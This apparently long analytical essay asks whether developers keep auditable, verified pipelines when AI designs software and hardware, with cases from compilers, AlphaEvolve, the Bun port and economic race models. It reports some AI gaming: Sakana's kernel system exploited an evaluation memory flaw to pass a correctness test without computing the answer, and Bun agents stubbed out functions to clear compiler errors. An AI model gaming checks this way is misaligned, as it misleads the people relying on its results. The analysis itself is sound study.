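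The agents then repeatedly compared the definitions and statements with the originals. This reviewing and repairing used about 59% of all tokens, while the main round of proof-writing used about 27%. Wang and colleagues think in retrospect that they could have stopped reviewing earlier. Even so, checking that the theorems were stated correctly took more work than proving them. The reviewers also had an original to compare with, which a team designing something new would not have.

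Wang and colleagues also used the new version to test whether AI can reduce the speed penalty. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, 24 hours of active time to make the compiled programs faster while preserving the correctness theorem. It added three proved optimisations, including loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body so that later passes can simplify several rounds together. On 29 small tests, the compiled programs took 11.7% less time than those from the original CompCert, which cut the slowdown against GCC from 26% to roughly 11%.

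The 11% is approximate because the measurements come from separate runs. The agent also tuned the compiler on the same programs that the researchers used to evaluate it, and compiling took twice as long as with the original. When Astra had the same time to improve the Coq version, it added no new proved optimisation and saved only 2.3%. Two other AI models added no proved optimisations to either version. Still, an agent has now designed and proved a loop optimisation within a day, whereas CompCert had gone without most of them for 18 years, largely because each one needed so much proof work.

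### AI-written proofs for existing software

Other researchers have tested AI on proofs that experts considered hard. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code to prove that one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Coq programs, is correct. The proof has about 7,800 lines and took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a closely related pass, but the agent had their proof as a template. According to Rinard, Paraskevopoulou also told the agent which technique to use and repaired two steps by hand.

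Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report the broadest result in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They worked on Iris, a Coq library for proving things about programs whose threads share memory. They gave Claude Code one lemma (an intermediate theorem) at a time and let it choose its own approach. Coq checked each attempt and returned any error, and the agent could try up to thirty times. Other checks rejected proofs with gaps and stopped the agent from dropping or changing a lemma.

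The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, along with 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI provers for Coq had proved 12% to 48% of their targets, mostly on easier material. However, people had already chosen the definitions and divided the argument into lemmas, which is a large part of a verification project. Human proofs of the Iris lemmas are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The result is strong evidence that AI can fill in proofs that experts have planned, but weaker evidence that it can plan them.

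Results for seL4 are more modest. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that companies can run on their own computers, since many can't send confidential code to an outside service. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, though on a different set of 340 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that language models failed to prove even after several rounds of error messages.

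Zhang and colleagues' model has only 7 billion parameters, so a large coding agent might do much better on seL4, as Claude Code did on Iris. But a company that has to keep its code in-house may be limited to small models, which are still far from automating proofs.

### Will verification become ordinary?

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He gives three reasons in *Prediction* (2025) and *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*. The first is that AI will make proofs vastly cheaper. The second is that a proof removes the need to review AI-written code by hand, which otherwise uses up much of the time AI saves. The third is that a proof checker rejects plausible nonsense, the typical failure of language models.

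The results since then support the first and third parts well. The second part is true of Axon, whose proved code Rinard never read, but it holds only if somebody has checked the theorem statements.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, made a similar case two months later in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He cites reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generates 25% to 30% of their new code, and warns that nobody is formally verifying the result. He has an obvious interest in more people using Lean, but his concern applies whichever proof assistant people use.

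Use of Lean is growing. Slides from Lean (2026) report more than 250,000 installations of its editor extensions and 9,000 public projects that depend on it, and list AWS, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. Many people use Lean for mathematics, though, so these figures don't show how much software people have verified with it.

One reply to Kleppmann is that writing specifications will become the main difficulty. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, responds to his prediction and points out that a proof guarantees only the properties somebody has chosen to prove. An example in de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, shows how much can depend on that choice. An AI system translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In simplified form, for all data under one gigabyte:

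decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is a useful guarantee, and the translated program also passed zlib's tests. But the theorem would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or to follow the format that other programs expect. Someone has to notice that these requirements are missing, which is harder for a product whose requirements are less familiar than a compression library's.

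In an abstract for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Anjana Rajan, who used to lead formal methods policy at the White House, argues that a system can be unpredictable even if every component behaves exactly as proved. At the same event, a Kansas State University team presented AI agents that write models, component contracts, code and proofs for systems built on seL4. People still help with design and validate the specifications at set points.

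### When unproved code gets cheaper too

AI makes ordinary software cheaper as well. De Moura cites a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile Linux, but has no proof of correctness. A developer deciding whether to verify software cares how much the proof adds relative to the cost of the software itself, and this ratio may fall more slowly than the cost of the proof.

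Suppose an unproved component costs 100 and a proved one costs 1,000, and AI makes both ten times cheaper. The proved one still costs ten times as much, but the difference falls from 900 to 90. A buyer who values the proof at 200 would have refused it before and would accept it now. If time is the main concern, however, the ratio may matter more than the difference, because the unproved product still reaches customers first. Axon's features were usually developed well before its proofs, and Rinard says the project was unverified most of the time. A company in his position could have shipped at almost any point without waiting for the proofs.

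AI may also make assurance more valuable. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation says in the same summit abstracts that AI analysis of code went from producing junk in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. If attackers can find bugs that easily, a company loses more by shipping them. But developers can use the same tools to find and fix bugs without proving their code correct.

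Some people rejected CompCert because it made their simulations 50% slower, and others needed a seL4 configuration that nobody had verified. AI can plausibly reduce both problems by making proofs cheaper, so these refusals are now weak evidence about what the same people would do next. AI changes little for developers who already had an easy option, such as those whose C programs would lose about 1% of their speed under CompCert, or those who never set the free compiler flag for signed overflow. If they still show no interest, the cost of writing proofs was probably never their main objection.

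## What have developers who use AI to design things chosen so far?

AI can reduce the work needed to produce proofs, but developers can also use it to produce more designs and check each one less. Several organisations that design software or circuits with AI have already faced this choice. Google DeepMind has published some of the most useful detail about what it checked and why.

### A formula that engineers can read

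AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. An engineer gives it a program and an automatic way to score new versions. A language model proposes changes, the system runs and scores each result, and the better versions go into later prompts as examples.

One of its first jobs was to improve Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Borg therefore ranks the available machines for each job, and AlphaEvolve found a new formula for the ranking:

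score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use the same share of both free resources.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because *c* and *m* are both 0.5. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free has an *m* of 0.25 and scores −3.25. The first machine ranks higher, so the second one's extra memory stays free for a job that needs it.

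According to the 2025 report on the system, *AlphaEvolve*, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Engineers tested it in a simulator and on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured its effect after deployment. Borg applies it only to machines that can already run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that is too small. Google DeepMind (2025) said the formula had been in use for over a year.

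Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The *AlphaEvolve* report says the team preferred the formula because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Developers rarely say so plainly that readability influenced a choice. But Google didn't have to give up any performance for readability, so we can't tell what it would have chosen if the neural network had performed better.

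### How Google checked AlphaEvolve's circuits and GPU code

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPUs, the chips that run much of the company's AI. Google required the final proposal to pass its verification methods, and the TPU's designers confirmed that it was correct. The change was small, and the synthesis tools found the same saving independently. The AlphaEvolve report says that proposing changes in Verilog, the language the engineers already used, helped them trust and adopt those changes.

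The checks were stricter for attention, the central calculation in most modern AI models. AlphaEvolve worked directly on code that a compiler had already optimised, in a format meant for debugging, not for editing by hand. The system compared every proposed change with the original on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The main routine ran 32% faster.

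This is the most thorough human check in any of these cases, though the report doesn't state how long it took. It was probably easy to justify because the code is short compared with a whole product, and Google runs the model at such a scale that a 32% gain could pay for weeks of expert work.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for TPU design. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it straight into its next generation of chips. The post doesn't explain how anyone checked the circuit, though Google presumably ran the usual equivalence checks. It is less clear whether the designers understood the circuit or simply accepted it because it passed.

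### Learned decisions in compilers and chip layout

AI can also make choices inside an existing tool without being able to produce an incorrect result. When LLVM compiles a function call, it decides whether to inline the function, which can make the program faster but also larger. LLVM traditionally decides with handwritten rules. In 2021 Google engineers published MLGO, which lets a trained neural network decide instead.

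The network only chooses whether to inline a function, and LLVM's ordinary code does the inlining. Both choices are legal, so a bad one makes the program bigger or slower but not wrong, unless it triggers an existing LLVM bug. An engineer can't easily say why the network chose to inline one function and not another, but can check the result the same way as before.

So Google has used a readable formula in one place and a neural network in another, although mistakes would do limited harm in both. Different teams made these choices several years apart, and in 2021 language models could not have written a good formula. Still, Google doesn't seem to require readability in every case.

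Similarly, engineers put AI-generated chip layouts through the same checks as any others. A layout determines where each part of a circuit goes on the silicon, which affects the circuit's speed, power use and size. Google published a reinforcement learning method for chip layout in 2021 and has used it for TPUs, and the big suppliers of chip design software sell their own AI layout tools. Engineers check that the wiring matches the netlist, the shapes obey the factory's rules, and signals arrive on time.

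Other researchers have disputed whether Google's method produces better layouts than older tools. But nobody had to give up a check to use AI here, because the checks never depended on knowing how a layout was made.

### Wireless chips that people do not understand

Chips for wireless devices contain metal structures, such as antennas and signal splitters, whose shape determines how they handle different frequencies. Engineers usually combine shapes whose behaviour they know. Researchers at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras instead used AI to find a shape that should produce the behaviour an engineer specifies. Their paper came out in *Nature Communications* on 30 December 2024, according to Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025).

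The lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, said the shapes looked random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the method produces complex structures in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks.

Designers clearly traded readability for performance here, but they may have given up less than it seems. Live Science reports that the system designs the chip as a single object instead of assembling it from established templates, and that no one understands those templates either. Engineers can also simulate a strange shape or measure a finished chip across the frequencies it is meant to handle. The loss would matter more when something went wrong, because a designer who doesn't know why a shape works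 has no obvious part to change.

Later work has allowed a wider range of designs. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a method that uses guided random search instead of a trained network. It can shape several layers of metal, whereas the Princeton system could shape only one. The resulting chips are smaller and perform better, but they are unlikely to be easier to understand.

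Both projects come from universities, which are rewarded for new results and don't have to repair a product in the field. A manufacturer might be more cautious.

### A million lines of Rust in 11 days

A commercial developer ported a much larger product, Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release much of the memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes.

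In 11 days, Sumner used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work cost about $165,000 and estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year without AI. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used one of its unreleased models, so the post also promotes his employer's product.

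The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and none of it compiled. Up to 64 agents at a time then worked through roughly 16,000 compiler errors and every failing test. When they tried to remove errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner changed their instructions to stop this.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks on each of the main platforms. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. He merged the port only when all of them passed on six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

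Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong. In one case, a reviewing agent found that code which had compiled without an error would free the same memory twice.

The port added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them all, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were finding real mistakes, and compared "a lot" of the old and new code himself. He also kept the translation close to the original so his team would recognise it. This kept the code fairly readable, but apparently nobody has read all of it.

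Sumner knows of 19 new faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line like this:

```
assert(insertStale(file))           // Zig: always runs insertStale
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file))   // Rust: missing from the released program
```

The function inside the brackets does necessary work and also returns a result to check. Rust removes `debug_assert!` lines from released programs, so that work no longer happened. Even a careful person comparing the two lines might have missed this.

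Another fault should have been easier to see. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 where the original used 2,048, and commented that the number was a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. Someone who read the comment would probably have asked about it, but the tests passed and the reviewing agents didn't stop the change.

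The port seems to have worked. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. Claude Code has used it since June 2026. Willison (2026) checked this independently and found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program.

Bun's developers have also added automatic checks since the port. Rust's compiler will check every future change, although it doesn't enforce all its memory rules in about 4% of the code. Another tool continuously runs Bun's parsers on generated inputs, and people review the fixes that agents propose for the bugs it finds. Nobody has proved that the Rust version behaves like the Zig one, so this evidence is much weaker than the AI-written proofs for CompCert, but it was enough for Sumner to ship the product.

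### When output grew faster than review

Sumner deliberately chose how to check one enormous change, but at an ordinary software company, human review can decline gradually as the number of changes grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it is added to the product.

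The developers reached the target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests. This is how review changed:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were now about 310. If the percentages in the table apply to the same dates, the number that received written comments rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more code than before, but they were still falling behind, as the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

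The developers' target counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for careful reading. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, since neither would reveal a hidden security flaw. The company also encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so it may have adopted AI more extensively than most companies.

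Research on other projects has found similar results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites findings that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. AI therefore increases the amount of code to review and may also lengthen each review.

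### Sakana's misleading speed-ups

An automatic check can replace a human reader only if the AI system can't get round it. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels (here, small programs for graphics processors). *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard AI library.

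Outsiders soon examined the programs and found that some of the results were false. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a reposted press report, says one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness test in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the admission.

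Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how an AI-written program can pass a test without computing the answer. The test first runs a trusted program, which leaves the right answer in memory. The AI-written program then reserves space for its own answer, gets the same piece of memory, and does nothing more. The test finds the right answer there and records the AI-written program as correct and extremely fast.

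Sakana's automatic check was faulty, and the search rewarded any program that exploited the fault. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls this a central failure of systems that repeatedly optimise code. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its speed tests twice and got very different results, a warning sign that a person could have noticed.

The AI agent that built Axon had less opportunity for this trick, because a checker that had been proved correct examined its optimisations. Google's engineers tested the attention code with ordinary random tests, but experts then confirmed the result. Sakana published impressive numbers without an equally strong check and had to withdraw some of its claims within days.

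### Did human reading go first?

These cases fit a pattern in which developers cut human reading first and keep their automatic checks, as Bun's developers and the company that He and colleagues studied did. Whether they cut it seems to depend mostly on the amount of output. An engineer can read Borg's formula in a minute, but reading the whole Bun port would have taken up most of the time that AI saved. Google kept expert review for a short routine that it would run constantly.

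But AI review was part of what replaced the human readers, and it is a weaker automatic check than a compiler or an equivalence checker. Those tools apply fixed rules, so an outsider who reruns them will get the same result. An AI reviewer gives an opinion, and it may overlook the same things as the AI that wrote the code. The reviewing agents on Bun caught serious bugs, but they also let through a number marked as temporary in a code comment.

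It also matters whether people could understand an unreviewed design if they tried. Bun is open source, so anyone can still inspect the Rust code if a problem appears. Nobody can review the Princeton researchers' metal shapes in the same way, because even their designers can't explain them. A company under pressure can pay people to review readable code later, but it would have to redesign a product that nobody can understand.

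No developer in these cases accepted a measured loss of performance to keep a design readable. OpenAI came closest, though with AI models themselves, when it said in December 2025 that it might make some sacrifice to keep its models' written reasoning legible enough for people to monitor. In September 2026 it reported that reasoning was less legible in GPT-6 Astra. Saying it might make a sacrifice is weaker evidence than making one, and we still have no direct estimate of *a*, the value of auditability itself.

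The cases also come mostly from developers who chose to publish, and most of the checking was for their own use. Outsiders can read Bun's code and rerun its tests, but they can't do the same with Google's circuits. Sakana's mistake became public quickly because outsiders could examine the programs. If the company had kept them private, its customers would have had only the false speed-up figures.

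## Would AI design developers abandon auditable pipelines under competition?

Most of the cases so far concern people deciding whether to adopt a verified compiler or kernel, whereas an AI design developer that already runs an auditable pipeline has to decide whether to abandon it. Habit kept programmers with GCC and LLVM, and it could also keep engineers with the checks they know. Established developers may therefore be a little more likely to keep their pipelines than the record of adoption suggests, though a new competitor has no existing process to keep. Other differences between compilers and AI design probably matter more.

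### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Just as CompCert's proof can't rule out mistakes in the source program, a proof that an engineering design meets its specification can't rule out mistakes in the specification. Many engineering hazards come from requirements that are wrong or missing.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them (about 15) and design and implementation in 15% (about 5). A proof that the design met its specification might have prevented those 5, and perhaps some of the 20% caused by changes after the equipment entered service. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE's *Out of control* (2003) says the findings still apply.

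The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example of the gap between compliance and safety. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that both Boeing and the regulator suggested the certification had followed the rules. It also concludes that MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down, didn't meet its own design requirements, so this isn't a clean case of a bad specification.

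If hazards in AI-generated designs also come mostly from specifications, a proof will prevent less harm than its strength suggests. Developers will then have less reason to pay for the proof and will be more likely to drop it. But outsiders can also read the specification, and letting them do so doesn't slow the product. A developer might therefore keep the specification open to outsiders after giving up the part of the auditable pipeline that restricts its optimiser. Omissions can be easy to fix once someone notices them. For example, Rinard dealt with Axon's misuse of a macOS register by having the compiler check for that register and two others.

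### Larger harms, often to other people

Compiler bugs are also an unusually mild hazard. Monniaux remarked that most industries don't worry about them, but he gave no measurement of their impact. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) measured it in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*. They took 45 since-fixed bugs that had made LLVM generate wrong code. For each bug, they compiled 309 packages from the Linux distribution Debian, totaling more than 10 million lines of code, with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix.

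Many of the bugs changed the compiled programs slightly, but the packages' own tests failed only three times in total. The researchers also examined some of the changed code by hand and found that the changes either made no difference or would matter only in very specific circumstances. The study didn't consider security, and the tests can't cover everything a program does. Still, the results suggest that most developers who ignored CompCert were taking a small risk.

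A faulty battery or bridge component could do far more damage, so decisions not to use CompCert tell us little about how a developer would treat a serious hazard. A larger possible loss should make the developer more likely to keep the auditable pipeline, but only if the developer expects to pay for that loss. If the victims are neighbours or other road users who can't recover their losses, the harm can be enormous without affecting the developer's choice.

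Few firms adopted proved tools, and those that did were far from typical. Airbus already used formal methods and had to satisfy a certification authority, and NIO had engineers who knew seL4 from university. An average developer would probably be less willing to pay for such tools, although the falling price of AI-written proofs makes adoption more likely.

### A rule for keeping the pipeline

These considerations fit into a simple comparison. A company that cares only about money should keep its auditable pipeline if

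k·d·R < p·L·f + S

The left side is the revenue it loses by keeping the pipeline, and the right side is what the pipeline saves it. Suppose the company uses AI to design battery packs, and could make better ones with a process that nobody can check. All the figures below are invented and cover one year:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Revenue | $100 million |
| *d* | Performance lost by keeping the pipeline | 5% |
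| *k* | Percentage of revenue lost for each 1% of performance | 1 |
| *p* | Fall in the chance of a disastrous fault | 0.1 percentage points |
| *L* | Harm such a fault would do | $10 billion |
| *f* | Share of that harm the company would pay for | Unknown |
| *S* | Other savings, such as certification credit | 0 |

Keeping the pipeline loses the company 5% of its revenue, or $5 million. It prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year (0.1% of $10 billion). The company breaks even if it would have to pay for half of that harm, so keeping the pipeline is profitable only if *f* is above 0.5.

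Now suppose customers compare battery packs closely and *k* is 3. The pipeline then costs the company $15 million in revenue. Even if the company had to pay for all the harm, the pipeline would save it only $10 million, so it would drop the pipeline. Liability is supposed to make a company treat harm to others as its own. It fails here because the company also counts sales that go to a rival as a loss, although they are not a loss to society.

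In practice *f* may be much lower than lawmakers intend. A company with $100 million in revenue can't pay $10 billion. If its assets and insurance come to $500 million, *f* can't exceed 0.05, and the pipeline saves it at most $500,000 a year. With *k* at 1, the company would give up at most half a percent of performance for that saving. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that injurers who can't pay in full tend to take too little care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) raises the same concern about AI companies and catastrophic failures.

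One remedy is to require companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they may sell a risky product. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but can weaken it when they can't. An auditable pipeline is one way to let an insurer observe that care. If the insurer charged less for a design it could check, the discount would become part of *S*. But such requirements can also shut out small companies worth having in the market.

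The rule leaves out the money a company saves on materials when it sells less, so the lost profit may be smaller than the lost revenue. It also leaves out customers who may pay extra for a product they can check, which would add to *S*, and managers who may care about hurting people even when it costs them nothing. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as interested only in profit, but they call this a kind of worst case and don't believe it is accurate. The biggest problem is that nobody has good values for *k*, *p* or *f* in any AI design business.

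### How a rival changes the choice

The value of *k* depends on what competitors do. If every battery maker keeps an auditable pipeline, customers can't get a better pack elsewhere, so each company loses sales only because some people decide to buy fewer packs. Suppose two similar companies would each have to pay for all the harm they cause. If only one keeps its pipeline, it loses $15 million in sales, $10 million of it to the rival. If both keep theirs, each loses $5 million. Either way, the pipeline saves its owner $10 million in expected damages.

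This table gives one company's yearly gain or loss compared with what it would earn if both had dropped their pipelines:

| | Rival keeps its pipeline | Rival drops its pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its pipeline | +$5 million | −$5 million |
| Company drops its pipeline | +$10 million | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $5 million more by dropping its pipeline. The rival is in the same position, so both drop theirs and gain nothing, although each would have gained $5 million if both had kept them. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They list five things that make cooperation more likely, including trust that the other side will cooperate. With these figures, trust alone is not enough, because a company certain that its rival will keep its pipeline still earns more by dropping its own.

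The other four factors concern the payoffs and offer more hope. A certification credit of slightly more than $5 million would make keeping the pipeline the better choice whatever the rival did. A rule that bound both companies would also work, and both would be better off.

Cooperation is also easier when companies compete repeatedly. If the company drops its pipeline and its rival retaliates a year later, the company gains $5 million in the first year and loses $5 million in every later year. A company that expects to compete for a long time should see that it would lose money overall. But the threat of retaliation works only if the rival can find out that the company has dropped its pipeline, and retaliation is harder to organise among many competitors.

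### What race models add

Race models examine a harsher situation, in which being first brings a large prize. In the best-known one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams try to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

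How hard a team races depends partly on enmity, *e*, which is how much it minds losing to another team. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are *n* teams, none of them knows anyone's capability, and all choose the same *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s*·*e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the two effects balance:

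s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this gives more than 1, they choose complete safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, the risk disappears. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions. A large μ corresponds to a small *d* in the rule for keeping a pipeline.

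In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, so an audit that revealed a developer's abilities to its rivals might do harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. The results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time. Companies that sell successive generations of products are closer to the second case, so openness seems more likely to help than to hurt them.

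Fudenberg and Koh also show that two firms can restrain themselves without a government. Their firms face a shared risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what is known about safety. Both firms race if the risk is low, the leader pauses until safety catches up if it is high, and either outcome is possible at levels in between. But a disaster in this model permanently ends both firms' profits, whereas a company whose battery packs catch fire may lose customers to its rivals. The shared risk for most design developers is therefore probably low enough that they would race, unless an accident could lead to a ban on everyone's products.

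Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs passing through a dangerous period of rapid progress. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way and much of the benefit is lost.

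Gan then divides the danger between two causes: the contest for the market and each lab's disregard for harm to the others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two catastrophe probabilities, but the contest's share is 65% when averaged over both orders of removal. That average falls to 44% if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't estimates for any real industry. They are consistent with the battery example, where the company still had a reason to drop its pipeline even when it had to pay for all the harm.

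He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. A rule for design developers could fail similarly if it required an audit but let each company decide how much of its process the auditor could see.

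### Do the assumptions fit design companies?

Race models assume that coming first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues call their analysis a pessimistic scenario with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and note that late entrants often do better. They also treat responsible development as all or nothing, whereas a real developer can drop one check and keep another. Makers of pumps or circuit boards usually share a market for years, so the models probably exaggerate the pressure on them.

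Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize those companies for failures. So a race to launch first need not eliminate checking if a product can't launch without it.

Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that supplies several competing firms. In this model, competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than maximises industry profit, but the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its investment. The same could happen in AI design, with manufacturers checking the designs they buy while the design system's supplier has less reason to make the system checkable.

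There is some experimental evidence from people, though not from design companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff, but increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

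The researchers expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest analyses. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need confirmation. The findings suggest that one well-known developer dropping its auditable pipeline could influence others more than a change in the penalty would.

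Stronger evidence comes from vehicle inspections. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* uses 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities, which compete for customers who want their vehicles to pass. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles, and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. Similarly, an AI developer that chooses its own auditor could keep a nominally auditable pipeline while auditors competed for its business by asking fewer questions.

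### Three forecasts

One forecast is that developers will abandon auditability unless a rule binds all of them. The battery example shows how this can happen even when every company would prefer to keep its pipeline. Government agencies waived the requirement for the Orange Book's higher classes when a compliant computer was older and more expensive, and most developers refused changes that made typical programs 10% slower. The main evidence against this forecast is that chip makers check their tools' work without being told to.

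They are also the best evidence for a second forecast, that developers will keep auditability wherever checking is automatic and cheap. As *d* approaches zero, so does the left side of the rule, and even a company that expects to pay for little of the harm has a reason to keep checking. Cryptography and Google's hardened C++ library fit this pattern, and AI is making more kinds of checking cheap. However, *d* could grow if AI systems find large improvements that no checker can handle. Developers might then accept weaker evidence, as makers of the fastest chips did with retiming.

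The cases agree fairly well on which conditions help developers keep auditable pipelines, but the record is too thin to predict what percentage will keep them, and arguably too thin for either forecast. Hardly any AI design developer in the known cases clearly faced a choice between performance and readability. In the battery example, changing *k* from 1 to 3 or *f* from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses the decision, and nobody knows either number well enough to rule out such a change.

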